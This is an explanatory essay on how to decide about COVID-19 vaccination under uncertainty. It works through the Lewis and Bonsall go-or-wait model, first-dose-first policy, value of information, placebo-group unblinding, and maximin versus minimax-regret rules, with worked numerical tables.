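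Other estimates of the infection fatality rate among old people were of the same order of magnitude. O'Driscoll and colleagues put it at 8.3 percent for people over 80 (summarized in University of Washington, 2020), and *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in France* gives 9.7 percent for the same group. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) found a rate of 4.7 percent among New Yorkers over 75 in the first wave.

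The public argument was mostly about a single average infection fatality rate for everyone. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, reported a median of 0.23 percent across 51 locations, while Brazeau and colleagues estimated 1.15 percent for a typical rich country. Part of the gap comes from differences between populations, since Brazeau and colleagues also estimated 0.23 percent for a typical low-income country, where people are younger. Because the risk depends on age, either average is a poor guide to one person's risk.

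### The Lewis and Bonsall model

Lewis and Bonsall put these quantities into one formula. They imagine a person who is offered a promising vaccine after its early trials but before any phase 3 results, roughly where Pfizer's vaccine stood in August 2020. The person can take it now ("go") or wait about four months for firm data. The expected utility of going, compared with waiting, is

expected utility = P(I) × IFR × VE − SAER

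P(I) is the chance of catching the virus during the wait, IFR is the infection fatality rate, VE is the vaccine's efficacy, and SAER is the chance that the vaccine causes a serious adverse event. Multiplying the first three gives the chance that the vaccine saves the person's life during those months. If that chance is greater than SAER, getting vaccinated now is better than waiting.

The formula treats every serious adverse event as a death, although most are not fatal. It also counts the vaccine's whole risk against early vaccination, although people who wait and then take the same vaccine face that risk too. Both assumptions bias the comparison in favor of waiting.

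Because efficacy and harm were unknown in this scenario, Lewis and Bonsall used two sets of estimates.

- **Cautious.** There is a one-in-three chance that the vaccine does nothing. Otherwise its efficacy is probably low, averaging 25 percent. The overall average is 2/3 × 25, or about 17 percent. For harm, they start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then update on 300 volunteers with no serious event. The average that results is 1/302, or 0.33 percent.
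- **Optimistic.** Every efficacy from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. The rate of harm lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, as for vaccines in routine use, and the average is about 0.014 percent.

The cautious rate of harm is very high for a vaccine. Lewis and Bonsall defend it with a review of phase 1 studies, in which the treatments caused 15 serious events among 24,988 participants. The rate in vaccine trials was about six times that in other trials, which would put it at about 0.4 percent. But they acknowledge that vaccines that reach phase 3 have already passed earlier screening. The cautious efficacy also looks too low by the standards of 2020. According to a 2018 review that they cite, 85 percent of vaccine candidates that reached phase 3 were later approved.

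### Who should have gone early

Take a person over 80 who lives with someone infected. Lewis and Bonsall use 0.4 as the upper limit for P(I), which is near the estimated chance of catching the virus from a household member. With a fatality rate of 8.3 percent and the cautious estimates, the calculation is

0.4 × 0.083 × 0.167 − 0.0033 = 0.0022

Among 10,000 such people, getting vaccinated early would prevent about 22 more deaths than it caused. The table gives the same calculation for younger people with a 10 percent chance of infection while waiting.

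| Person | P(I) | Fatality rate | Net lives saved per 10,000, cautious | Net lives saved per 10,000, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80, infected household member | 40% | 8.3% | +22 | +165 |
| Aged 57, average risk | 10% | 0.60% | −32 | +1.6 |
| Aged 57, half the average risk | 10% | 0.30% | −33 | about 0 |
| Aged 20 | 10% | 0.03% | −33 | −1.3 |

Under both sets of estimates, taking the vaccine is a net benefit for the oldest person and a net harm for the youngest. For the 57-year-old, the result depends on how safe and effective we expect an untested vaccine to be. Under the optimistic estimates, the benefits and risks almost exactly balance for a 57-year-old in better than average health.

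The household example is a little artificial because protection in Pfizer's trial appeared only about ten days after the first dose, and by then someone living with an infected person would often have caught the virus. The 40 percent figure better fits someone who is likely to be exposed to the virus at some point during the four months, such as a resident of a nursing home with repeated outbreaks. On the cautious estimates, the gain for the very old becomes a small loss if the New York fatality rate of 4.7 percent is used instead of 8.3 percent.

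Expected utility changes sign where P(I) × IFR equals SAER ÷ VE. On the cautious estimates this is a 2 percent chance of dying of COVID-19 during the wait, and on the optimistic ones it is about 0.03 percent. With the central estimates of Brazeau and colleagues, those thresholds translate into ages:

| Chance of infection while waiting | Going early is better from age (cautious) | Going early is better from age (optimistic) |
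|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 81 | about 34 |
| 10% | no age group | about 50 |
| 1% | no age group | about 75 |

Most people's risk of infection put them in the lower rows of the table. Lewis and Bonsall put the chance of infection over three months at around 1 percent even in countries with poorly controlled epidemics. In the placebo group of Pfizer's trial, people fell ill at a rate equivalent to about 2.4 percent over four months, not counting asymptomatic infections. The model therefore supports early use for a minority at high risk. It gives little support to China's decision to offer an unproven vaccine to its military in June 2020, since even a soldier in his late twenties with a 40 percent chance of infection would be slightly worse off taking it under the optimistic estimates.

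By December 2020, the trials had measured efficacy, previously a guess, at 95 percent. If protection against death was as good, the 57-year-old of average risk would gain from getting vaccinated at once as long as the vaccine killed fewer than about 1 recipient in 1,750. For the 20-year-old, the limit was about 1 in 35,000. Pfizer's trial put an upper bound of about 1 in 7,200 on the rate of unseen injuries. For harms that appear within weeks, that was low enough to reassure the 57-year-old but not the 20-year-old, who had to rely on the record of earlier vaccines. Governments later used the same kind of comparison to set age limits after some recipients developed clots.

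On December 30, 2020, the JCVI applied similar reasoning to children. It advised offering the vaccine only to those at very high risk of exposure and serious illness, such as older children with severe neurological disabilities who needed residential care. It asked doctors to tell parents how limited the safety data were for anyone under 16. The data were no better for these children than for others, but their risk from the virus was far higher. The committee also held that vaccination should on balance benefit the child who receives it. It would not recommend vaccinating children mainly for the sake of adults who could be vaccinated themselves.

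### An error in the published figure

Lewis and Bonsall report that people at the very highest risk, with P(I) at 0.4 and a fatality rate of 20 percent, would reduce their risk of death by about 2 percentage points on the cautious estimates. They conclude that vaccinating 50 such people would save one life. Their stated inputs give a different answer:

0.4 × 0.2 × 0.167 − 0.0033 = 0.010

That is 1 percentage point, or one life per 100 people vaccinated. The paper's optimistic figure, 4 points, does match its inputs, as does its statement that these people would stop benefiting if average efficacy fell to about 4 percent. The error may have come from leaving out the one-in-three chance that the vaccine does nothing, which would give 1.7 points, rounded to 2, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The discussion section gives the range as 1 to 4 percent, which agrees with the recalculation.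 Correcting the error halves the benefit for these people, but the benefit is still positive.

### What the model leaves out

The formula includes deaths from COVID but leaves out long COVID and weeks in the hospital, which makes the vaccine look worse than it should. Counting every serious adverse event as a death has the same effect. If only one in ten of those events were as bad as death, the cautious threshold would fall from a 2 percent risk of dying during the wait to 0.2 percent.

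Other omissions make the vaccine look better. Old people often respond weakly to vaccines, so those with the highest fatality rate may also get the lowest efficacy. Vaccination might also make a later infection worse, which would amount to negative efficacy. Lewis and Bonsall consider this a more serious gap, but they found the effect too poorly understood to model. The formula also leaves out rival vaccines. A person who takes a weak vaccine in August may get less protection from a better one in December if the first interferes with the second.

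An individual's calculation also leaves out the effect on other people. A vaccine that blocks transmission protects unvaccinated people too, which could in principle justify vaccinating young people who spread the virus before old people, who are more likely to die of it. Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, tested this idea in a simulation of the English epidemic that included transmission. Vaccinating the youngest adults first led to an average of 84,500 deaths between December 2020 and September 2021, compared with 61,200 for the order England used, which put the oldest first. Accounting for transmission did not change the priority based on individual risk, at least that winter, because infections were already so common when vaccination began that slowing their spread would have taken too long.

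Lewis and Bonsall go further and call the 50 percent efficacy threshold used by regulators dubious. They argue that a safe vaccine with 15 percent efficacy would be better than nothing for many people, and that doctors routinely prescribe statins, which cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by about 25 percent. Their argument is right for a single patient with no other option, but a regulator also has to consider that a weak vaccine can take up factories, staff and public patience needed for a better one a few months later.

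### One dose or two

Once vaccines were authorized, there were not enough doses for everyone. Some scientists proposed giving as many people as possible a first dose of an mRNA vaccine and delaying the second dose beyond the usual three or four weeks, a policy known as "first doses first."

Suppose there are 100 doses for 100 people, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of falling ill in the coming weeks. Without a vaccine, 10 of them would fall ill. Giving 50 people two doses each, at 95 percent efficacy, would prevent 4.75 cases. Giving all 100 people one dose each would prevent more if a single dose has an efficacy above 47.5 percent.

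The calculation changes if some people are in more danger than others. Let e₁ be the efficacy of one dose and e₂ that of two, and suppose the next person in line has k times the risk of the first. Giving each of them one dose is better when e₁(1 + k) is greater than e₂, which means

k > e₂/e₁ − 1

If the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, k corresponds to an age gap. The last column below shows how much younger the next person must be for a second dose for the older person to save more lives than a first dose for the younger one. This assumes that both are equally likely to be infected and that the vaccine is as effective against death as against illness.

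| Efficacy of one dose | Cases prevented, one dose for 100 people | Cases prevented, two doses for 50 people | Age gap at which the second dose is the better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.75 | 1 year |
| 65% | 6.5 | 4.75 | 9 years |
| 80% | 8.0 | 4.75 | 19 years |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.75 | 33 years |

The comparison depended on the efficacy of one dose, which the trials were not designed to measure. *Vaccines and Decision-Making with Imperfect Data*, a December 2020 essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in The Insight, estimated it at 65 to 80 percent by eye from the chart of cases in Pfizer's trial. Calculations that left out the first days after the injection, before immunity could develop, gave higher figures. *Shooting at a Moving Target* cites 92.6 percent for Pfizer's vaccine and 92.1 percent for Moderna's. The trials could not show how long one dose's protection would last,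 because nearly everyone in them got the second dose on schedule.

Britain had started in December with Pfizer's authorized three-week interval. Around the turn of the year, as the more contagious Alpha variant spread, the JCVI recommended extending it to as much as 12 weeks. According to *Serological responses and vaccine effectiveness for extended COVID-19 vaccine schedules in England*, the committee relied on early trial data showing nearly 90 percent protection after one dose. Emerging evidence also suggested that AstraZeneca's vaccine worked better with a longer gap. But no formal trial had tested a 12-week interval for Pfizer's vaccine, and the United States and most of Europe kept to the trial schedules.

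Critics were concerned that protection from one dose might wear off before the second arrived. Tufekci noted that early data suggested people over 65, who were at greatest risk, might need the second dose most. She also worried that departing from the tested schedule would damage confidence in the vaccines. She wanted a trial that would randomly assign volunteers, such as health care workers, to one dose or two, and thought it could produce useful data within three months.

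The same arithmetic can be used to check the objection about waning. If one dose gave 80 percent protection at first and this fell steadily over 12 weeks, it would have to drop to about 15 percent before the average fell to 47.5 percent and the advantage disappeared. A decline that fast was possible, but nothing in the trial data pointed to it. The trials also showed only what the two-dose schedule did for the people who got both doses. Keeping to that schedule was safer for people who had already had their first dose, but it left those still waiting with no more protection than the placebo group.

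Canada had more evidence when it extended its interval between doses in March 2021. *Understanding the COVID-19 Vaccine Policy Terrain in Ontario Canada* reports that data from several countries by then showed 70 to 80 percent protection from one dose for up to two months. Officials projected that the longer interval would reduce deaths by 7.5 to 9.7 percent over a year. They made exceptions for people at the highest risk, such as residents of long-term care homes, which is consistent with the formula for k when the next person in line is in much less danger.

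An early British study, *Robust antibody responses in 70–80-year-olds*, found that more than 94 percent of previously uninfected people aged 70 and over had antibodies three weeks after one dose of Pfizer's vaccine. Antibodies don't guarantee protection, but the result eased the worry that one dose would do little for older people. A longer gap between doses also strengthened the response to the second. Keeling and colleagues estimated from antibody levels that two doses of Pfizer's vaccine prevented 88 percent of symptomatic Alpha infections with a 12-week gap and 82 percent with a short one. For AstraZeneca's vaccine the figures were 80 and 66 percent.

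In the same simulation, Keeling and colleagues estimated that England's longer interval prevented between 4,000 and 9,000 deaths and between 32,000 and 72,000 hospital admissions by September 2021. The paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives 4,600 additional deaths under a three-week interval, or 7,400 if the shorter interval also made the vaccine less effective, but the totals in its table differ by 8,100 and 13,700. In both sets of figures, fewer people died with the longer interval. However, the simulation assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way if hospitals had been fuller, which Keeling and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. Tighter restrictions would probably have prevented some of those deaths, but the estimate doesn't include the harm the restrictions would have caused.

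The critics' concern about how well a single dose protected people became more pressing when the Delta variant arrived. In May 2021 Britain shortened the interval between doses to eight weeks because officials doubted that one dose protected well enough against Delta and wanted vulnerable people to have both.

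## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

Britain moved to a 12-week gap between doses without waiting for a trial of it. Whether such a wait is worthwhile depends on what people might do differently with the new evidence.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. If x stands for the result of a further study, then

value of information = E[maxₐ EU(a | x)] − maxₐ EU(a)

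The first term is the expected utility of the best action once the study's result is known, averaged over every result the study might give. The second is the expected utility of the best action on present evidence. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (Vervaart, Strong and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to work out whether a health authority should adopt a drug now or wait while a running trial continues. As *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* points out, information has value only if it changes the decision. If the same action would be best whatever the study found, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

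Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open when one of the alternatives cannot be undone. The idea goes back to two papers from 1974, one by the economists Arrow and Fisher and the other by Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could become farmland. An ordinary analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. That leaves out a third choice, which is to preserve the forest for now and decide after learning what it is worth. Clearing it now gives up that choice. (Economists often call this quasi-option value, because they also use "option value" for something else.)

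Option value is never negative, but this doesn't mean that waiting is always best. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist who had confused the two. Waiting also gives up whatever the action would have achieved in the meantime, and that loss can be larger than the option value. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, put the comparison into a rule for investors. They should act now if

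cost of delay > chance that waiting reveals a mistake × size of the mistake

The rule doesn't include good news because a person who waits and then learns that the vaccine is safe will take it anyway, having only lost two months of protection. Waiting helps only if the news is bad enough that the person is glad they didn't take the vaccine.

Waiting therefore pays only if four conditions hold together:

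- New evidence will arrive before the person has to decide. Uncertainty that nobody can soon reduce is no reason to delay.
- Some possible result would change the choice.
- Acting now is hard to undo. If it were easy, the person could act at once and reverse course on bad news.
- The delay costs less than the expected gain from the evidence.

A government can stop a vaccination program, as the United States did in December 1976, but a recipient cannot undo an injection. A government therefore has less reason to wait than a single recipient who faces the same risks. But stopping helps only people who have not yet been vaccinated, so it helps less when a campaign moves quickly. By the time the US program stopped, 45 million Americans had been vaccinated. Vervaart and colleagues add that a decision to adopt a drug can be costly to reverse and may remove the manufacturer's incentive to supply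 more data.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, but also cannot undo the damage from warming that continues while they wait. In the vaccine case, some of the people who waited would die of COVID-19.

### Two months of waiting at 72 and at 20

Suppose that a 72-year-old could take the vaccine now or wait two months for more safety data. The chance of infection during those months is 4 percent, the infection fatality rate is 1.7 percent, and the vaccine prevents 95 percent of deaths. The cost of delay is

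0.04 × 0.017 × 0.95 = 0.00065

or about 6.5 deaths per 10,000 people who wait. Now suppose that the feared harm kills 1 recipient in 1,000, which is 10 per 10,000. Waiting pays only if it has at least a 65 percent chance of revealing that harm in time (6.5 ÷ 10).

For a 20-year-old with the same chance of infection and a fatality rate of 1 in 10,000, the delay adds only about 0.04 deaths per 10,000 people, so a chance of about 0.4 percent is enough to justify waiting. These inputs are illustrative, and the results are sensitive to them. If the chance of infection were 1.2 percent, roughly the rate of illness over two months in Pfizer's placebo group, the threshold for the 72-year-old would fall to about 20 percent.

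The chance that waiting reveals a harm equals the chance that the vaccine has the harm times the chance that two more months would expose it if so. Someone who puts these at 5 percent and 80 percent gets 4 percent. That is far too low to justify waiting at age 72, but it is ten times the chance that would justify waiting for the 20-year-old.

A fatal harm as common as 1 in 1,000 was hard to believe in by December 2020, however, at least if it struck within weeks, because the trials would almost certainly have shown it. For rarer harms, waiting has to be more likely to reveal something:

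| Rate of the feared harm, if it is as bad as death | Chance of revealing it that justifies waiting at 72 | Chance of revealing it that justifies waiting at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 65% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 7,200 | waiting never pays | 2.7% |
| 1 in 16,000 | waiting never pays | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | waiting never pays | 38% |

If a two-month wait has a 4 percent chance of revealing the harm, the 20-year-old should wait when the harm affects 1 in 7,200 but not when it affects 1 in 16,000. A rarer harm also takes longer to detect, so the chance of revealing it in two months would be below 4 percent.

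All these thresholds are minimums, because a person who discovers the harm and refuses the vaccine also loses its later protection. That loss hardly matters at age 20, but at 72 it can determine whether waiting is worthwhile. If the 72-year-old's chance of infection after the two months is above about 2 percent, waiting would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to reveal the harm. Above about 6 percent, a vaccine that killed 1 recipient in 1,000 would still be worth taking, so discovering the harm would not change the choice.

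The chance of infection is hard to know while an epidemic is growing. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, studied the timing of epidemic control measures in general. Missing and late reports both make a growing epidemic look smaller than it is. If only half of infections are reported, and the reports arrive one doubling time late, the official count is a quarter of the true figure. People who rely on the latest case numbers during a surge will therefore underestimate the risk of waiting.

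### Letting other people go first

In early 2021 many people planned to wait and see how the vaccine worked out for others. This can be sensible for one person, because millions of others will produce the evidence anyway and one more recipient would add almost nothing to it. But if everybody waits, they get no new evidence and the virus keeps killing people.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where the information arrives whatever the decider does, from dependent learning, where only acting can produce it, as when an oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. Learning about the vaccine was independent for a single person, but for the world as a whole, learning about its rare harms was dependent, because only a very large number of injections could reveal them. Fisher and Hanemann note that dependent learning strengthens the case for some action,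 but how much action depends on how quickly the returns diminish. By the rule of three, 150,000 recipients without a case would rule out a harm more common than 1 in 50,000, and another 150,000 would only lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

Some people therefore had to be vaccinated first, though not everyone had to be vaccinated at once. The obvious people to start with were those for whom waiting was most dangerous. In the example above, a two-month delay was 170 times as dangerous for the 72-year-old as for the 20-year-old. Old people could go first in their own interest, and young people could learn from their results without anyone making a sacrifice. Governments that gave old people priority because doses were scarce also produced evidence in roughly this order.

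Vaccinating older people first provides little evidence about harms that mostly affect the young, such as heart inflammation, so some young people also have to get the vaccine early.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Another way to reduce the harm from waiting is to get the evidence sooner. Some people proposed human challenge trials, which could produce results within weeks. In these trials, researchers give a vaccine or a placebo to a small group of young, healthy volunteers and then expose them all to the virus. Ordinary trials need tens of thousands of participants because so few catch the disease. If exposure infected half of the unprotected volunteers, a challenge trial with 50 people in each group would produce about 25 infections in the placebo group and one or two in the group that received a 95 percent effective vaccine.

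That would have been most valuable in the summer of 2020, when nobody knew whether any of the vaccines worked and the go-or-wait model's recommendation depended heavily on the assumed efficacy. But a challenge trial of this size would have provided almost no evidence about rare harms, because 50 vaccinated volunteers without an injury rule out only rates above about 1 in 17. It also wouldn't have shown how well the vaccine protected old people. The FDA would still have wanted two months of safety follow-up in thousands of recipients, and by the time the ordinary trials had that follow-up, they also had enough cases to measure efficacy. A challenge trial would therefore have saved less time than it first seems, unless regulators had also accepted less safety data.

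Doctors also had no reliable cure for volunteers who became seriously ill. At a fatality rate of 0.03 percent, infecting 100 people carries about a 3 percent chance that one of them dies, and others might have symptoms for months. Supporters could reply that the volunteers would accept this risk knowingly, and that thousands of people were dying every day. That reply is persuasive only if the trial would make the vaccine available sooner.

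Challenge trials might have been more useful later, for finding out how long protection lasts. *Ethical Considerations for Unblinding and Vaccinating COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Placebo Group Participants* (Stoehr, Hamidian Jahromi and Thomason, 2021) mentions them among the designs researchers could consider as ordinary placebo groups became harder to keep.

### How vaccination ended the comparison

In the cases discussed so far, acting early either produced evidence or didn't affect it, but it can also destroy evidence. Once a trial's placebo group takes the vaccine, investigators can still follow its members, but they no longer have a randomly chosen unvaccinated group for comparison.

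The FDA had warned in October 2020 that unblinding a trial (telling participants which injection they had received) could not be reversed and that "controlled follow-up is lost forever" (Doshi 2021, *Covid-19 vaccines*, in the medical journal The BMJ). Krause and Gruber argued that an emergency authorization should not in itself require unblinding. They pointed out that losing the placebo groups could jeopardize full approval and make it harder to test other, possibly better vaccines.

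Most people in the placebo groups were vaccinated within months. By April 13, 2021, Moderna had offered its vaccine to everyone in its placebo group, and 98 percent of them had taken it. AstraZeneca's trial in the United States, Chile and Peru had 32,450 participants, a third of them on placebo. As other vaccines became available, participants could learn which injection they had received and then get vaccinated outside the trial. *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* (Sobieszczyk, Maaske and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in its main analysis, 76 percent of the placebo group had done so by the end of July 2021, compared with 18 percent of the vaccine group.

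By the end of the AZD1222 trial, only 335 people in the placebo group, or 3.1 percent, had two years of follow-up before any vaccination outside the trial, compared with 17.2 percent of the vaccine group. Shoemaker, Soboleva and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Long-Term Safety and Immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19)* that this difference ruled out a formal statistical comparison. If an illness strikes 1 person in 1,000 each year, fewer than one case would be expected among 335 people in two years.

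Those who stayed unvaccinated were also no longer a fair sample, because older participants and health care workers became eligible for other vaccines first and left the comparison early. Some people may have been vaccinated without telling the investigators. On day 180, about 22 percent of the placebo recipients who could be assessed had an antibody pattern consistent with unreported vaccination. Sobieszczyk and colleagues estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 65 percent over the longer follow-up, but methods that tried to correct for the uneven departures gave 59 to 62 percent.

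The loss was only partial, because two-thirds of the placebo group completed the study and the investigators recorded serious adverse events for two years, whether or not people had taken another vaccine. Investigators could spot a striking new illness in records like these, but a modest rise in a common one would be very hard to detect without the placebo comparison.

### What the placebo recipients were owed

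Judith Munz, a 68-year-old social worker, volunteered for Johnson & Johnson's trial and guessed from her lack of symptoms that she had received the placebo. She then learned that placebo recipients might have to wait up to two years for the vaccine. "I am owed that vaccine," she told Zimmer and Weiland (2020) of the New York Times. Richard Peto, an Oxford statistician, said in the same article that placebo recipients should be the last to get vaccinated. He and 17 other experts, including a senior FDA regulator, had just argued that vaccinating them early would destroy the chance of reliable long-term evidence.

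The case for Munz's side is partly about fairness, since volunteers had taken a risk for everyone else's benefit and now other people were getting the vaccine they had helped to test. *Vaccine trials during a pandemic* also argues from foreseeable harm: some placebo recipients would inevitably fall ill or die if they stayed unvaccinated, and researchers knew how to prevent most of this. At the rates seen in Pfizer's trial, keeping its roughly 21,700 placebo recipients unvaccinated for another year would lead to about 1,500 more COVID-19 cases than vaccinating them. Stoehr and colleagues add that the original consent no longer covered the risk, because the virus had spread more widely and more contagious variants had appeared.

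Peto's side could answer that hundreds of millions of people stood to gain from better evidence. The World Health Organization's policy brief *Emergency Use Designation of COVID-19 candidate vaccines* (2020) held that early authorization did not establish a vaccine as the best proven intervention, so trials could keep using placebos without breaching research ethics. But it advised investigators to let high-risk participants find out whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo as soon as they became eligible for a vaccine, and to encourage the others to stay in the trial.

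In practice, nobody could keep the groups intact, because participants were free to leave. By mid-December, hundreds of health care workers had already dropped out of Moderna's trial to get vaccinated, according to Science's *Makers of Successful COVID-19 Vaccines Wrestle With Options for Placebo Recipients* (2020). A refusal to offer the vaccine would have preserved a shrinking and increasingly unrepresentative group, so it would have been worth less than Peto's argument suggests. The useful question was how to keep as much of the evidence as possible, and Science described three plans:

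| Plan | Who gets the vaccine | Main advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's | Placebo recipients, as they become eligible in their area | The placebo group shrinks more slowly | Those at highest risk leave first |
| Moderna's | All placebo recipients at once | Simple, and it would use trial doses that were about to expire | The comparison ends early, and young volunteers seem to jump the queue |
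| Blinded crossover | Everyone gets two more injections: vaccine for the placebo group, placebo for the vaccine group | Everyone gets the vaccine, and nobody knows who had it first | Tens of thousands of extra visits and new consent forms |

The blinded crossover, which the Stanford epidemiologist Steven Goodman recommended to the FDA, turns the trial into a comparison between early and late vaccination. *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover* (Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate efficacy after the switch. Suppose that 25 people in the vaccine group and 125 in the placebo group fall ill in the first period, so efficacy is 80 percent. After the placebo group is vaccinated, 41 people in the early group and 39 in the late group fall ill. If the late group is now 80 percent protected, as the early group was at first, it would have had 39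 × 125/25 = 195 cases without the vaccine. The early group's efficacy is now 1 − 41/195, or 79 percent, so its protection has hardly faded.

This method detects fading protection much better than it detects harm. Follmann and colleagues found that a crossover could often detect a fall in efficacy from 90 to 75 percent but had little power to detect a doubling of the disease rate in a small vulnerable subgroup. It would also miss any injury that continued at a steady rate after vaccination, because both groups would suffer it equally once everyone had the vaccine.

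Lindsey Baden, a lead investigator of Moderna's trial, had co-written the paper by Follmann and colleagues and saw the merits of a crossover, but thought it was too late to get approval at 99 sites and new consent from 30,000 people. Peter Marks of the FDA agreed that the design would have been valid from the start, and said, "Missing that may have been a casualty of working at warp speed." Of the four US trials that *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes, only Novavax's used a blinded crossover, beginning in April 2021. If the other companies had written one into their original plans, they could have kept more of the evidence without denying anyone the vaccine.

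Another proposal was to run new placebo trials in countries that had little or no access to vaccines. Stoehr and colleagues supported this if local people were involved and the placebo was justified. *A new definition for global bioethics* treats such proposals as a double standard, since participants in poor countries would receive a placebo when effective vaccines were already in use elsewhere. Rich countries could also change this lack of access by sharing doses.

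### How long to wait before full approval

Pfizer applied for full approval in May 2021 with about six months of data. The FDA had never set as clear a minimum for approval as for emergency use. Its June 2020 guidance called for the usual six months of safety follow-up and for tracking COVID-19 cases, ideally for one to two years. A WHO expert group had recommended at least 12 months, or until an effective vaccine was in use locally. Doshi noted that since 2006 the FDA had approved six vaccines that were the first against their disease, after main trials lasting a median of 23 months.

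Doshi asked why full approval was urgent when Americans could already get the vaccines under emergency authorizations, which have no fixed expiry date. Fourteen authorizations for Zika tests were still active in 2021, although that emergency had ended in 2017. By Bernanke's rule, this is a strong argument. Delaying authorization in December 2020 would have led to many deaths, but delaying full approval the following spring would have kept the vaccine from almost no one who wanted it, so even a small chance of useful evidence could justify waiting.

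The delay still had some drawbacks. Cody Meissner, a pediatrician on the FDA's advisory committee, told Doshi that approval would reassure people who were undecided, give anyone injured access to a better established compensation program, and help get the vaccine to children in poor families. It could also make mandates easier to defend. Doshi replied that it was backwards to approve a vaccine to support mandates or persuade people that it was safe, and Meissner answered that the FDA would approve it only once convinced of its safety. If approval led to mandates, they would most affect people who had chosen to wait, which is a reason to ask for more evidence than voluntary use requires.

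The weak point in the case for a longer delay was that, with Moderna's placebo group gone, another year would have added follow-up of vaccinated people but almost no randomized comparison. That follow-up could have revealed a late and unusual illness, but health records from millions of recipients could do that with or without approval. Some of the other evidence Doshi wanted did not require a long wait. Although regulators had accepted data from related products on where the vaccines travel in the body, the companies could have studied this in the vaccines themselves during the rollout. The FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021.

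## Rules for choosing when probabilities are not agreed

Whether to wait depends partly on how likely the vaccine is to have a hidden harm, and under deep uncertainty people cannot agree on that likelihood. Decision theorists have devised rules that don't use probabilities, but these can lead to opposite choices even in a very small problem.

### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose a government can offer a new vaccine to everyone now, or make everyone wait until researchers know whether it causes a delayed harm. The figures below are invented and show deaths per million people from the disease and the vaccine combined.

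| | The vaccine is safe | The vaccine has a late harm |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Expected utility can be calculated with subjective probabilities, which are a person's own degrees of belief. If p is the decider's probability of a late harm, the expected number of deaths per million from offering the vaccine is

100(1 − p) + 2,000p = 100 + 1,900p

Waiting leads to 1,000 deaths. Offering is therefore better if p is below 900/1,900, or about 47 percent.

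Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worst case, offering the vaccine leads to 2,000 deaths and waiting leads to 1,000, so the government waits. It would wait even if it thought the late harm had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, as it would under the strictest versions of the precautionary principle.

Minimax regret is the rule that picks the option whose greatest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. That shortfall is the regret of an option:

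regret of action a in state s = (best result possible in s) − (result of a in s)

Offering has a regret of 0 if the vaccine is safe and 1,000 if it has a late harm. Waiting has a regret of 900 if the vaccine is safe and 0 otherwise. If the government must treat everyone alike, it waits, because 900 is less than 1,000. But it could also vaccinate only a share d of the population. Its regret would then be 900(1 − d) if the vaccine is safe and 1,000d if it has a late harm. The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

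d = 900 ÷ (900 + 1,000) = 0.47

Vaccinating 47 percent of people cuts the greatest possible regret to about 474 deaths per million. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), Charles Manski gives the general formula for the share of people to treat. It divides the largest possible gain from the new treatment by the sum of that gain and the largest possible loss from it. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has done much of the work on applying minimax regret to medicine.

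The break-even probability and the minimax-regret share are both 900/1,900, or about 47 percent. Under expected utility, everyone gets the vaccine if p is below 47 percent and nobody does if p is above it. Under minimax regret, 47 percent of people get the vaccine whatever anyone believes about p.

The three rules disagree here only because the invented harm is so severe, killing about 1 recipient in 530. Narcolepsy after Pandemrix affected about 1 young Finn in 16,000. A harm that common would add only about 60 deaths per million even if every case were fatal. Offering the vaccine would then lead to about 160 deaths at worst, compared with 1,000 from waiting. Offering would dominate waiting, meaning it would be better in every state, so all three rules would select it.

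### A third state

The table leaves out a third state, in which infection itself has late harms. Suppose that in this state offering the vaccine leads to 300 deaths per million and waiting leads to 3,000.

| | The vaccine is safe | The vaccine has a late harm | Infection has a late harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 100 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The worst outcome of waiting is now 3,000 deaths, so under maximin the government switches from waiting to offering the vaccine. (If it can divide the population, it vaccinates 54 percent, which limits deaths to about 1,540 per million.) It switches only because it added a possibility to its list, without learning anything about the vaccine, and it would switch however unlikely that possibility was.

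Minimax regret also changes, though less abruptly. The largest regret from waiting rises to 2,700, so the share to vaccinate becomes 2,700/3,700, or 73 percent. The new state affects expected utility in proportion to its probability. If that probability is 1 percent, the break-even probability of a late harm from the vaccine rises only from 47.4 to 48.3 percent.

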